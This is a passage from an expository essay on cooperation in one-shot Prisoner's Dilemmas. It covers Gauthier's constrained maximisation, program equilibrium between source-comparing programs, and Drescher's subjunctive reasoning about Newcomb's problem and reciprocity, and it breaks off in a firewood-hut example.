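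Suppose that defecting alone is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3 and cooperating alone 0. Everyone starts from the 1/3 that mutual defection brings. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 whenever she meets one of her own and they recognise each other, and loses her 1/3 whenever a straightforward maximiser fools her. On average she gets

1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 each time he fools a constrained one, so on average he gets

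1/3 + 2rq/3

The constrained maximiser does better when p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. If half the population is constrained (r = 0.5), recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. When it is exactly three times as likely, for example with p at 0.6 and q at 0.2, both kinds of people average 0.4.

With the letters used earlier for the payoffs, the condition for any symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma is

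p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S)/(r(R − P))

The required ratio falls as the gains from cooperation rise and as constrained maximisers become more common:

| Share of constrained maximisers | Ratio needed, payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 | Ratio needed, bells and statues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 2.11 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 1.44 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 1.22 |
| 9 in 10 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

The first column of ratios suggests that such a population could be hard to start. A few constrained maximisers among many straightforward ones need to be very good judges of character, though they need much less skill when the gains are as large as in the exchange of bells and statues.

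The calculation assumes that two constrained maximisers either recognise each other or both defect. Sometimes only one will recognise the other, so she cooperates and gets 0 while he defects and gets 1. Their average of 1/2 is better than the 1/3 they would each get if both defected, so this simplification doesn't favour Gauthier's conclusion. A more serious worry is that p and q may not stay fixed. Straightforward maximisers gain by looking trustworthy, and if they get better at it, q rises.

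### Acting on a disposition

Even if recognition is good enough that it pays to be a constrained maximiser, it may still be irrational to act as one, because when the time comes, defecting brings more whatever the other person does. On this view, a constrained maximiser had good reason to become someone who acts irrationally. Some causal decision theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem: it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, but one-boxing is still irrational.

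It is also unclear what such a disposition could be. If it is a mechanism she can't switch off, it makes her cooperate without giving her a reason to. If it changes her preferences so that she cares about keeping her word, then cooperating maximises her utility and she is no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Gauthier replied that his critics should have assessed dispositions before acts. He held that an act is rational if it expresses the disposition that would serve a person best over all the choices she will face. Whether an act is rational therefore depends on the facts that make that disposition the best one. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) accordingly presents Gauthier's conclusion as holding only under certain conditions.

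The reply has some strange consequences. A man might escape blackmail because everyone knows that he would ruin himself sooner than pay. This disposition serves him well until a reckless blackmailer tries anyway. By Gauthier's principle it would then be rational for the man to ruin himself, although he would gain nothing by it. A defender could restrict the principle to dispositions that leave people better off even after they have acted on them. Hume's farmers would pass this test, since a farmer who returns help still ends up with more corn than if neither had helped, but the blackmailed man would fail it. The restriction is reasonable, but anyone who judges acts one at a time will ask why past benefits should bear on a choice that can't change them. Gauthier later stopped describing rational agents as constrained maximisers, though he still held that they would sometimes take less than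 they could get by maximising directly.

Like the second farmer, a partner in acausal trade faces the temptation to give nothing in return, because it may conclude that the other side has already given. Gauthier's proposal would remove this temptation by evaluating the agent's whole way of choosing rather than each separate choice. The main dispute is still whether an agent can rationally stick to that way of choosing.

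### From visible intentions to fixed programs

Even if you can read someone's intentions perfectly, you may doubt that she will carry them out. Conditional intentions can also conflict. If one player intends to copy the other, and the other intends to do the opposite of the first, they can't both succeed. If each intends to copy the other, they could both cooperate or both defect, and their intentions don't determine which.

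According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nigel Howard, who founded metagame theory and is not the J. V. Howard of the symmetry argument, avoided such conflicts by arranging the players' strategies in levels. In the ordinary game, each player cooperates or defects. At the next level, one player chooses a rule for responding to the other's move, such as copying it. At the third level, the other player chooses a rule for responding to that rule. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, in which one player copies and the other cooperates with a copier and defects against anyone else. But a player whose intention to copy has already won the other's cooperation still gets more by defecting, and the theory of levels gives the other player no reason to expect anything else.

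The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided this problem by treating conditional strategies as designs for agents, since a program can't abandon its strategy the way a player can abandon an intention. He wrote a program that approximates constrained maximisation. It cooperates with copies of itself and with programs that always cooperate, and it defects against programs that always defect. He also wrote a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only with programs that would cooperate if it cooperated and defect if it defected. It scores the same as the first program against all of these except the program that always cooperates, from which it gets 5 points instead of 3.

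Danielson's programs can run one another to find out how they would respond, which can lead to an endless loop. If two programs each run the other before choosing a move, neither may ever choose one. A program that only compares texts avoids this problem because it never runs its opponent.

### A program that cooperates with its own text

McAfee described a program that cooperates when it recognises the other program in a 1984 technical report, and Howard described one in 1988, in the paper that also set out his symmetry argument. That argument requires a player to believe that the other player is like him, whereas a program can check whether its opponent is like itself. According to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), both programs always return an answer, cooperate with themselves and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Program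 equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits Howard with introducing the idea, though McAfee's report is four years older.

A program needs access to its own text to compare it with an opponent's. It can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Programmers solve this with quining, in which the program stores a template and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as material for rebuilding its full text. Howard wrote his algorithm in both English and a programming language.

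Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) named the idea and gave a general theory of it. The paper starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In its example, two programmers must each decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space. Each wants the other to share but would rather not share their own, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both submit programs to a computer, which lets each program refer to the other.

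1. Each programmer submits this rule: if the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate, and otherwise defect.
2. The computer compares the two texts.
3. They are identical, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 3 points.

Neither programmer can do better by submitting something else. A cheat would like to copy the rule, so that the other program cooperates, and then defect. But an exact copy does exactly what the original does, which is to cooperate. To make it defect, the cheat must change at least one character. The texts are then different, and the other program defects too. This table gives the results of some possible submissions against the matching program, with the usual points:

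| What you submit | Your move | The other's move | Your points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| A program that always defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| A program that always cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| A copy with the two moves swapped | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| A copy with one extra space | Defect | Defect | 1 |

A pair of programs like this is a "program equilibrium", meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz saw it as giving an exact meaning to offers such as "I will cooperate if you will".

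A program's text is much harder to fake than an agent's character. In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama compares the matching program with the economist Arthur Robson's "secret handshake" mutants, which recognise each other by a signal. Robson also described a "sucker punch" mutant, which gives the signal and then defects. This trick doesn't work against the matching program, because any program with the same text behaves the same way.

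No program can exploit the matching program, so Gauthier's q is zero. The matching program therefore does better than constant defection however rare it is, as long as it sometimes meets a copy. Nakayama shows that among programs that always cooperate, always defect or match, only the matching program is evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once it is common.

The game theorist Ken Binmore also considered programs that could read each other, and compared their code numbers to labels on their foreheads, but he still thought it irrational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He wanted a rational player to be able to exploit opponents who play badly and to cope with opponents who reason differently. The matching program does both crudely, by defecting against every program whose text differs from its own. It gets 5 points against a program that always cooperates,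 whereas a constrained maximiser would cooperate with that program and get 3.

### One text, two tasks

Tennenholtz gave each player a number that its program could consult, so two identical programs could make different moves. The bell-lover and the statue-lover could both submit a program that says that if the two texts are the same, player 1 makes statues and player 2 casts bells, and otherwise each makes what it likes. This answers a question that Lewis and Hofstadter left open, which is what counts as "doing the same" when the players want different things. Here the two agents do the same thing by adopting a rule that assigns a task to each of them.

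Program equilibrium does not settle the terms of exchange, however. Tennenholtz proved that it can produce any result the players could reach through independent choices, including random ones, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold it to. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma this minimum is 1 point, which both players get if both defect. There is therefore also a program equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then averages 1.5 points and player 2 averages 4. Player 1 can't do better by changing its program, because any change would bring it at most 1 point.

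The agents with unequal skills might likewise settle on 100 bells and 40 statues, Gauthier's 88 and 41.2, or 50 and 45. Each of these deals is a program equilibrium, but the two agents prefer different ones. Program equilibrium explains how a deal can hold without a court to enforce it, but the agents need some other way to choose a deal and write the same terms into both programs. Gauthier's rule for fair bargains could provide one if both agents accepted it.

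### Why one extra space breaks the deal

The matching program defects against an opponent that follows the same rule but has an extra space in its text. Each program would cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but against each other both defect and get 1 point. Nakayama reports that Howard noticed this drawback himself. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques, each cooperating only with its own members. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

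A program could carry a list of acceptable texts, but somebody would have to draw up the list in advance and give everyone the same one. Cooperating with every program that behaves in the same way would be better, but no program can do this reliably. Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory, implies that no general procedure can decide from the texts of two programs whether they always behave alike.

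Nakayama therefore proposed a narrower test, in which a program cooperates with its "kin", the programs that descend from a common ancestor. Descendants might differ from the ancestor only in having redundant instructions, and a procedure for recognising them can exist. This lets many differently written programs cooperate, but it still excludes some that behave identically. Suppose that X is a matching program, and that Z cooperates if the opponent's text is X's text and defects otherwise. X and Z respond in the same way to every opponent. But when they meet, Z cooperates because it is facing X, and X defects because Z's text is not X's, so Z gets nothing.

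Later programs by Barasz and colleagues cooperate if they can prove that the opponent will cooperate with them, so two programs can cooperate even when their texts are quite different.

### Reading the other player is a form of contact

Gauthier and the writers on programs added a clear condition for cooperating, which Lewis's argument and the symmetry argument both lack. A constrained maximiser or a matching program has a policy for every kind of partner and cooperates with only some of them. It also bases its choice on a model of the particular partner, either a judgement of character or a complete program text, rather than on a belief about what all good reasoners do.

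But the players obtain their models through causal contact. In Tennenholtz's game, the computer shows your program the text of mine, so what I write affects what your program does. A causal decision theorist can accept the argument at every step, because writing a different program would cause yours to defect. The players can cooperate without settling whether to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Gauthier's people learn about each other from faces, past conduct and gossip, which are also causal channels. Neither method works for the bell-lover, whose text or reputation will never reach the statue-lover.

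The two agents could try to work out each other's text by reasoning alone, but the matching program cooperates only if the texts are identical. If a text has 1,000 characters and an agent gets each one right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 23,000. Agents who know each other only approximately need a rule that tolerates differences. They also need a reason to cooperate when nothing they do can affect the partner, a problem that neither Gauthier nor Tennenholtz had to solve.

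## Drescher on choosing what one cannot cause

The computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to explain why an agent should give something up for a partner it can't affect. In *Good and Real* (2006), he set out to show that consciousness, choice and ethics all fit into a purely mechanical universe. His ethics depends on the unusual claim that people can have a choice about facts that their actions neither change nor cause.

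Drescher restated the claim in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, "Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation", which a LessWrong member published as *Transcript*. He told his audience that he had no formal theory and would only try to persuade them, through intuitive examples, of the answers a successful theory should give.

### Choosing in a deterministic world

In the book, Drescher defends determinism, the view that the state of the universe at one moment and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Tom Clark writes in a 2006 review, also titled *Good and Real*, that Drescher relied on Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe keeps branching but the whole evolves deterministically. Drescher also held that past, present and future are equally real. This makes choosing look pointless, since your future actions already exist.

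Drescher answers, in a passage that Clark quotes from the book, that choice is a mechanical process. An agent examines assertions about what would be the case if it took this or that action, then selects the action whose result it prefers. Saying that the agent didn't really choose because the outcome was already settled is like saying that a motor didn't really exert force because its turning was already settled. In the talk, he made the same point about adding a list of numbers.

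The talk also has an example set in a virtual world. A computer program specifies how this world begins and how to calculate each moment from the one before, so nothing in it could turn out differently. One inhabitant stands with fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left, and since it prefers the fruit, it moves right. The agent was never going to move left, but its reasoning about that move is part of why it doesn't. An agent that did nothing, on the grounds that everything was already determined, would go without fruit. Drescher concluded that an event can be worth acting for even if it is impossible to change. An engineer who wanted agents to achieve their goals would build them to choose, and natural selection would favour choosers too.

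One reader of the transcript objected that Drescher was wrong to call the agent's action unalterable. If the laws and the earlier state of the universe imply that the agent moves right, it is impossible for those laws and that state to hold while the agent moves left. It doesn't follow that moving left is impossible in itself, just as a bachelor can marry even though nobody can be a married bachelor. The reader thought the main argument survived this correction. That seems right, because the argument needs only the premise that the agent's move depends on its deliberation, which the reader also accepted.

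### The raised hand

So far, the agent has a choice only about things that it causes. In the talk, Drescher went further with an example about his own right hand. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and say that its total state at a given moment has property P if the laws of physics, applied to that state, imply that Drescher's right hand is raised exactly a billion years later.

Suppose he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had property P. He only has to raise his hand. If he would prefer it to have lacked P, he keeps his hand down. Neither choice changes the past. Nor does it cause the past to be one way or the other, since causes in the ordinary sense come before their effects. Drescher described causal relations as specifying how the universe computes its later states from its earlier ones, and no such computation runs from the hand to the distant past.

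Drescher nevertheless claimed to have exactly as much choice about whether the ancient state had P as about whether to raise his hand now. In a deterministic universe both facts are equally fixed, and if that is no reason to stop choosing whether to raise his hand, it is no reason to disregard the ancient state either. A "would be if" relation links the two: if he were to raise his hand, the state would be one that had P. Clark reports that the book calls such a link between an action and something the agent wants a "subjunctive means-end relation".

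The example matters in practice if money depends on it. Suppose someone will pay Drescher $10 if the ancient state had P, and will separately pay him $1 for keeping his hand down.

| | The ancient state had P | The ancient state lacked P |
|---|---|---|
| He raises his hand | $10 | $0 |
| He keeps it down | $11 | $1 |

Whatever the ancient state was, he gets $1 more by keeping his hand down, so dominance reasoning recommends keeping it down. But the definition of P rules out two of the four outcomes, so he gets $10 if he raises his hand and $1 if he keeps it down. This is a Newcomb problem with a perfect link between act and payoff and no predictor. Arif Ahmed later used similar bets about the past to argue against causal decision theory.

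A causal decision theorist can reply by using "would" differently. In a deterministic universe where Drescher's hand stays down, raising it would have required either a different past or a departure from the actual laws. David Lewis, whose account of such statements Drescher mentioned in the talk, usually kept the past fixed and allowed a small departure from the laws shortly before the act. On that account, if Drescher had raised his hand, the ancient state would still have lacked P and he would have lost a dollar. Drescher keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary. He said that Lewis's formulation, and a more recent one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, were not necessarily the right ones for making choices.

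Leslie and Lewis disagreed in the same way about what to hold fixed, but their example needed a double, while Drescher's needs only one person and the laws of physics. The strongest point in his favour is that he can't raise his hand and reasonably expect the ancient state to have lacked P. However, P is an artificial property, because Drescher defined it by what the state leads to. Nothing in the example suggests that ordinary facts about the past, such as whether it rained on a given day, depend on whether anyone raises a hand. The example shows that one can have a choice about something one doesn't cause, but Drescher turned to Newcomb's problem for a fact that anyone would care about.

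### Taking one box

The predictor in Drescher's talk takes a detailed snapshot of the region around you a few minutes before you choose, and runs a simulation of it faster than real time to find out what you will do. Drescher recommended taking only the opaque box, and his argument has two steps:

1. If you take only the opaque box, then the state of the universe at the time of the snapshot was one that leads, by physical law, to your taking only that box.
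2. If the state was like that, the simulation showed you taking only that box, so the million is there.

The first step repeats the raised-hand argument and runs backwards in time. The second step is ordinary forward causation. Together they connect your choice to something you want, even though your choice does not cause it.

Drescher admitted that prediction this good is physically somewhat implausible, but thought it logically possible as long as the predictor doesn't have to simulate itself. The opaque box helps because it hides the result of the simulation from you when you choose, so the predictor doesn't have to work out how you would react to its own prediction.

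Drescher also answered the complaint that the problem just punishes rational people, like an exam that gives points only for wrong answers. An exam-taker who doesn't know about the rigging can only regret having studied, but the person choosing boxes knows the rule in advance and can take it into account. This answer shouldn't persuade a convinced two-boxer. Knowing that an exam is rigged helps because you haven't yet written your answers, whereas in Newcomb's problem the predictor has already sealed the box. The chooser can take the rule into account only if the choice still makes a difference, in Drescher's sense, to what is inside, which is the point in dispute.

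### Taking one box when you can see the million

Drescher then made both boxes transparent. The predictor now simulates what you would do if you saw $1,000,000 in the large box. If you would take that box alone, the predictor puts the million there, and if you would take both, it leaves the large box empty. If you walk in and see the million, Drescher advises leaving the $1,000 where it is.

He had already presented this version in the book. In comments gathered on LessWrong as *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, he stressed that his predictor need not forecast what you will really do. It asks what you would do in the event of seeing the million. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher, gives the more common form of the puzzle in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where a demon simply predicts whether you will take one box or two. The difference matters because people may respond differently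 to a full box and an empty one:

| What you do if the large box is full | What you do if it is empty | A predictor that forecasts your actual choice | Drescher's predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | Fills the box | Fills the box |
| Leave the $1,000 | Take both | Is right either way | Fills the box |
| Take both | Take both | Leaves it empty | Leaves it empty |
| Take both | Leave the $1,000 | Is wrong either way | Leaves it empty |

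The common form of the story doesn't determine what the second kind of person finds in the box, and it makes a perfect predictor impossible for the fourth kind. Drescher's rule gives a definite result for all four kinds.

Causal decision theorists will take both boxes, as they do in the original problem. Plain evidentialists will too, because once you can see the million, the probability that it is there is 1 whichever option you choose, so taking both is worth $1,001,000 and taking one is worth $1,000,000. Drescher disagreed with both camps. He reasoned that if you were to take both boxes, the large one would have been empty, even though you can see that it is full. As before, your taking both would mean that the earlier state of the universe was one that leads you to take both on seeing a million, and from such a state the predictor would have left the box empty.

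Drescher called this verdict "shockingly counter-intuitive" and did not claim to have proved it in a short talk, but he pointed out that people who accept it do better than people who reject it, because those who reject it never see a million. The advantage doesn't require perfect prediction. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, and that everyone takes both boxes on finding the large one empty. People who would leave the $1,000 beside a full box can expect $990,010, and people who would take it can expect $11,000.

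These are averages for kinds of people, worked out before anyone looks into the boxes, so they are open to the objection Gauthier's critics raised, that a useful disposition can lead to irrational acts. Gauthier replied that we should judge dispositions before acts. Drescher defended the act itself by appealing to what would be the case if you acted otherwise, so his argument depends on whether his account of that "would" is sound.

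Another reason for leaving the $1,000 doesn't depend on Drescher's relation. If the predictor's simulation is detailed enough, you may be unable to tell whether you are the real person or the simulated one. Suppose you care about the real person's winnings, expect the real person to choose as you do, and assign probability s to being the simulation. Leaving the $1,000 then brings the real person $1,000,000 in either case. Taking both brings $1,001,000 if you are real, but only $1,000 if you are simulated, because the predictor will leave the real box empty. Leaving the $1,000 is therefore better if s is greater than 0.001. This reason is purely causal, since the simulated choice comes before the predictor fills the box. Dawn Drescher (a different writer from Gary Drescher) examined how the predictor's method changes the advice of both decision theories in *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's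 Problem* (2022). She was unsure whether evidentialists could succeed by committing themselves beforehand, but thought that uncertainty about which person one is did seem to work.

This alternative would not be enough for Gary Drescher, who needs a reason for leaving the $1,000 that also applies to your dealings with the people whose decisions matter to you in ordinary life. Those people aren't running simulations of you, so you can't suspect that you are in one of theirs.

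Drescher needs the claim that one can have reason to act for the sake of a benefit one already knows one has, because in his ethics one has often benefited from others' good behaviour before one's own turn comes. If seeing the benefit removed the reason to act for its sake, nobody who had already received help would have a reason to give any. Evidentialists have the same problem with Hume's second farmer, who already knows what the first one did, so his choice is no longer evidence about it. Drescher said in the talk that someone who cooperates already knowing that others have cooperated with them is acting for the sake of something they know they have, as the person with the transparent boxes does.

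In another of the book's variants, the predictor runs two simulations, a random event affects the outcome, and the agent finds the large box empty. Drescher argued that the agent should still give up the $1,000, for the sake of the million it would have received if the random event had gone the other way. If the odds are even, for example, and the million goes only to people who would leave the $1,000 however the event turned out, those people average $500,000, while people who always take the $1,000 get only that. But the agent with the empty box knows that it has lost, and nobody in its situation will ever get the million. Drescher noted that the sacrifice is easier to justify if the event is a quantum one and Everett is right, because the million does arrive in another branch. Someone who regards the other outcome as a mere possibility has much less reason to accept his advice.

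### Causation, correlation or something in between

A 2009 review of *Good and Real* on the Bayesian Investor blog agreed with Drescher's conclusions but not with his reasoning. The reviewer described the subjunctive relation as halfway between causation and correlation, and found that it behaved very much like causation. The reviewer argued that Drescher should have called it causation if the two are equivalent. Otherwise, the reviewer saw no reason to treat it as more than a correlation, which would not be a reason to act.

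The reviewer preferred to call Drescher's relation causation and held that taking one box in Newcomb's problem causes the money to be there. On this view, you make a choice before you notice making it. You have in effect already chosen when the predictor takes its snapshot, and that choice causes both the prediction and your later act of picking up a box. This keeps causes ahead of their effects, and it is plausible for a predictor that works a few minutes in advance. It fails for the raised hand, because nobody had chosen anything a billion years ago. Some philosophers would call that case causation too, since they define a cause as anything it makes sense to do in order to bring something about. But on that definition causal decision theorists could take one box, and their disagreement with evidentialists would disappear. Drescher kept the ordinary meaning of "cause", under which causes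 precede effects. A different name for his relation avoids confusion, though the name doesn't affect whether one should act on the relation.

The other half of the objection is harder to answer, because Drescher has to explain why some correlations are reasons to act and others are not. According to Clark, Drescher approaches the subject through the example of crossing a street safely. Suppose a careful pedestrian crosses only when the road is clear. Knowing that she is crossing is then excellent evidence that no truck is coming. But when she can see a truck, she should not reason that it would not be there if she stepped out. Drescher's claim about the transparent boxes has the same form, since he says that the million you can see would not be there if you took both.

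The raised-hand argument doesn't distinguish between the two cases. If the universe is deterministic and the pedestrian steps out, then the distant past was such that she would step out. Some pasts of that kind include a truck and some don't, and the argument gives no basis for choosing which to consider. An obvious difference is that the predictor filled the box by working through your decision, while nothing about the pedestrian's decision went into sending the truck. Her decision depends on the truck, not the other way round. A theory that made this difference precise would justify leaving the $1,000 without also justifying stepping in front of the truck, but Drescher did not have one.

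At the end of the talk, Drescher said that a fully convincing case would need a convincing theory of the "would be if" relation, which he had not presented. He described the view sketched in his book as a "modified evidentialist" theory. Like evidentialism, it gives weight to links that are not causal. The modification must at least exclude links like the one between pedestrian and truck. It must also let the agent set aside what it can see when it asks what would be the case if it acted differently, which plain evidentialists never do. Clark, who was sympathetic to the book, was not persuaded by this part of it after a first reading, though he did not conclude that Drescher was wrong.

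Drescher later devised a case that shows how much the theory leaves open. The predictor simulates your choice between the transparent boxes as before, and also runs an unrelated computation, E. It puts the million in the large box if either the simulated you leaves the $1,000 or E comes out true, but not both. You see the million. The question is whether, if you took both boxes, the large box would be empty or E would have come out true, giving you both sums. One commenter pointed out that some people take both boxes and get the million, because E is true for them, and asked why you shouldn't choose to be one of them. Drescher answered that you shouldn't if taking both would mean that the box was probably empty. This answer holds E fixed and lets the contents of the box vary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was developing his own decision theory, found that intuitive but conceded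 that it wasn't firmly established. The results of E and the simulation are both mathematical facts, so supposing that either had come out differently is equally contradictory.

### Subjunctive dependence in functional decision theory

In the talk, Drescher hoped that Yudkowsky and others were converging on a more rigorous theory. Starting in 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published one called functional decision theory, and acknowledged Drescher's book among earlier work with similar ideas. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that the agent computes. The agent asks which output would have the best results if everything that computes the function produced it. They call the relation between two physical systems that compute the same function subjunctive dependence. Calculators on Mars and Venus computing the same sum will show the same answer, though neither affects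 the other, because both displays depend on what the sum comes to.

This is a better reply to the Bayesian Investor review than Drescher had. The relation isn't causation, because a sum is not an event in time. It is also narrower than correlation. In the medical versions of Newcomb's problem, the disease doesn't depend on what the patient's decision function returns, so the functional theorist, unlike the simple evidentialist, sees no reason to give up the pleasant habit. Nor does the truck compute anything about the pedestrian. The predictor does compute your decision, and a functional theorist will leave the $1,000 in the transparent version for much the same reasons as Drescher. The raised hand fits less well, because the laws of physics link it to the ancient universe, which was not carrying out Drescher's deliberations.

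The theory still needs an account of "would be if", and the account must cover a harder kind of supposition. To compare options, the agent has to consider what would follow if its function returned something other than what it does return, which is like asking what would follow if 507 divided by 13 were 40. Yudkowsky and Soares had no general method for answering such questions. They also left open when two agents who are only roughly alike, as any two people are, count as computing the same function.

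Drescher raised a related worry about an earlier relative of the theory, in which the agent represents its situation as a program that calls the agent's own decision procedure. Whoever writes that program decides where the procedure appears, and putting it inside the predictor already assumes that the prediction depends on the decision. He thought several programs might describe the same problem faithfully yet lead to different recommendations. Another commenter replied that such a problem must be underspecified, because programs that agree on every combination of inputs and outputs should yield the same advice.

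In 2010, Drescher proposed a case in which the predictor is so simple that the agent can simulate it completely. Such an agent knows what the predictor has done, so it may conclude that the prediction no longer depends on its choice and take both boxes. If the predictor can foresee that much, the opaque box is empty. An agent with too little computing power to simulate the predictor might take one box and find the million. Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with noticing a similar problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a powerful player faces a simpler one. Some defenders of the newer theories answered that the simple predictor is no more dependent on the agent than a rock is. Drescher agreed that this followed from their definition of dependence, but thought it an open question whether that definition was the right one for making decisions.

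## Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity

In *Good and Real*, Drescher based an ethical theory on his account of choice. If it makes sense in Newcomb's problem to leave $1,000 behind for the sake of a million that your choice does not cause, it may also make sense to help someone for the sake of help that your choice does not cause. He called this reason to cooperate "subjunctive reciprocity", after the "would be if" relation. If I were to cooperate, others in similar positions would too, though I do not cause them to.

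### Two competent players

Drescher began with two people who play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, for these sums:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $99, $99 | $0, $100 |
| You defect | $100, $0 | $1, $1 |

The players write down their moves without communicating, and each cares only about her own expected payoff in this one game. Drescher assumed that both are able to find the correct answer, that each knows this about the other, and so on, which is Hofstadter's condition of superrationality. He did not assume determinism or a predictor. As *Transcript* records it, the argument has these steps:

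1. Both players face the same problem, and both will solve it correctly.
2. If I, as a correct solver, were to cooperate, then cooperating would be what correct solvers of this problem do.
3. The other player is also a correct solver, so the other would cooperate too. Likewise, if I were to defect, the other would defect.
4. So I would get $99 if I were to cooperate and $1 if I were to defect.
5. A good result that would obtain if I acted can be a reason to act, even though my act does not cause it.
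6. So I should cooperate, as a means to the other's cooperation.

Hofstadter had already made most of these points, but he answered the causal objection with a story about concerts. Drescher answered it with a general premise about choice, the fifth step, which he had already defended using the examples of the raised hand and the boxes.

The second step is easier to doubt. Suppose the correct answer is in fact to defect. Then if I were to cooperate, I would be making a mistake, and nothing would follow about what the other player does. Drescher holds my competence fixed and lets the correct answer vary with my choice. A critic holds the correct answer fixed and lets my competence vary. This table shows what I get under each approach:

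| Suppose the correct answer is to | I follow it | I depart from it, and the other's move stays the same | I depart from it, and the other's move changes with mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $99 | $100 | $1 |
| Defect | $1 | $0 | $99 |

A choice can't be correct if a player who knew it was correct could gain by departing from it. If the other player's move stays the same, cooperating fails this test, because defecting would bring $100 instead of $99, and defecting passes. If the other player's move changes with the first player's, defecting fails, because cooperating would bring $99 instead of $1, and cooperating passes. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which assumption to use.

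Drescher's earlier examples support his argument only in part. In the case of the raised hand, the laws of physics link his action to the ancient state of the universe. Two players in separate rooms are linked by no such law, but by the stipulation that both solve the problem correctly. The raised hand therefore shows, at most, that some non-causal links are worth acting on, not that the link between the players is one of them. Drescher compared that link to arithmetic, as Hofstadter had, and thought that people routinely predict one another fairly accurately by solving the same problem themselves.

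Drescher also accused his opponents of a kind of fatalism. He thought the intuition that it is futile to act for the sake of the other player's cooperation is the same one that makes all choice seem futile in a deterministic universe. A causal decision theorist can reply that fatalists ignore the effects of their own actions, while causal theorists count all of those effects and nothing else. Drescher's charge is fair only if the "would be if" relation already matters to choice, so the charge can't be used to show that the relation matters.

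### How alike the players have to be

Perfectly competent players are rare, so it matters whether the argument still holds when the other player is only somewhat likely to choose as I do. By the evidential formula, with Drescher's payoffs, it holds even if the other player is only slightly more likely than not to make the same choice. If p is the probability that our choices match, the expected payoff in dollars is 99p for cooperating and p + 100(1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better when p exceeds 100/198, or about 0.505. With a p of 0.51, cooperating is worth $50.49 and defecting $49.51.

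The threshold is far below the 0.714 for the usual payoffs because Drescher chose generous ones, in which a player who cheats gains only one extra dollar.

But Drescher may not be able to use this calculation. The evidential formula counts every reason for expecting a match, including reasons he has to exclude. Suppose two players grew up in the same town, where schools teach children to share. If I cooperate, that is some evidence that the lessons worked, and so some evidence that the other player will cooperate. But the other player's schooling would have been the same if I had defected. Cooperating because of this correlation would be like the pedestrian's mistake of stepping out so that there would be no truck. Drescher's p can therefore include only the correlation that would still hold if I chose differently, and he had no method for separating it from the rest.

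Counting only the players who accept the argument, as with Hofstadter's friends, avoids this difficulty. Suppose a share s of the people I might be playing would make whatever move I made, and my choice has no bearing on the others. Cooperating then brings me an average of 99s dollars through the first group and costs me one dollar, so it is better when s is greater than 1/99. If one stranger in 50 reasons as I do, I come out 98 cents ahead by cooperating. The number of others who cooperate doesn't matter, because with these payoffs defecting brings exactly one dollar more whatever the other player does. With the payoffs in Badici's case, the same argument requires ten strangers in eleven to reason as I do.

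This version uses only the link Drescher argued for between competent solvers, combined with ordinary uncertainty about who the other player is. It leaves out people who reason partly as I do, who are probably the majority. Drescher hoped that imperfect reasoners would have enough of a "would be if" relation to justify cooperating, though perhaps a weaker one, but he said he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of the question.

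### Helping someone who will never help you

Drescher granted that two people seldom face each other in perfectly symmetric positions, but he thought a broader form of the argument applied much more often. The person you help need not be the person who helps you, because your decision about one person can be symmetric to someone else's decision about you.

Drescher's payoffs also arise in a hypothetical hut on a mountain trail, where one hiker stays each night and none ever returns. A hiker who finds a bundle of firewood in the shed has a warm night, worth $99 to her. In the morning she can spend an hour cutting a bundle for the next hiker, or keep the hour, which is worth $1 to her. Nobody keeps a record, and the hikers never meet. A hiker who finds wood and cuts none gets $100, one who finds wood and cuts some gets $99, one who finds none and cuts none gets $1, and one who finds none but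 cuts some gets nothing.

Ben stayed in the hut last night, Ana is there tonight, and Carla will arrive tomorrow. No two of them are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, because Ana can do nothing for Ben and Carla can do nothing for Ana. They can't return favours or build reputations.

Suppose the hikers have to cut their wood in the evening, before they can open the shed. Ana doesn't yet know what Ben did. If she thinks Ben is like her, her choice is evidence about his, and an evidentialist in her position will cut the wood if doing so raises the probability that the shed is full by more than about one percentage point.

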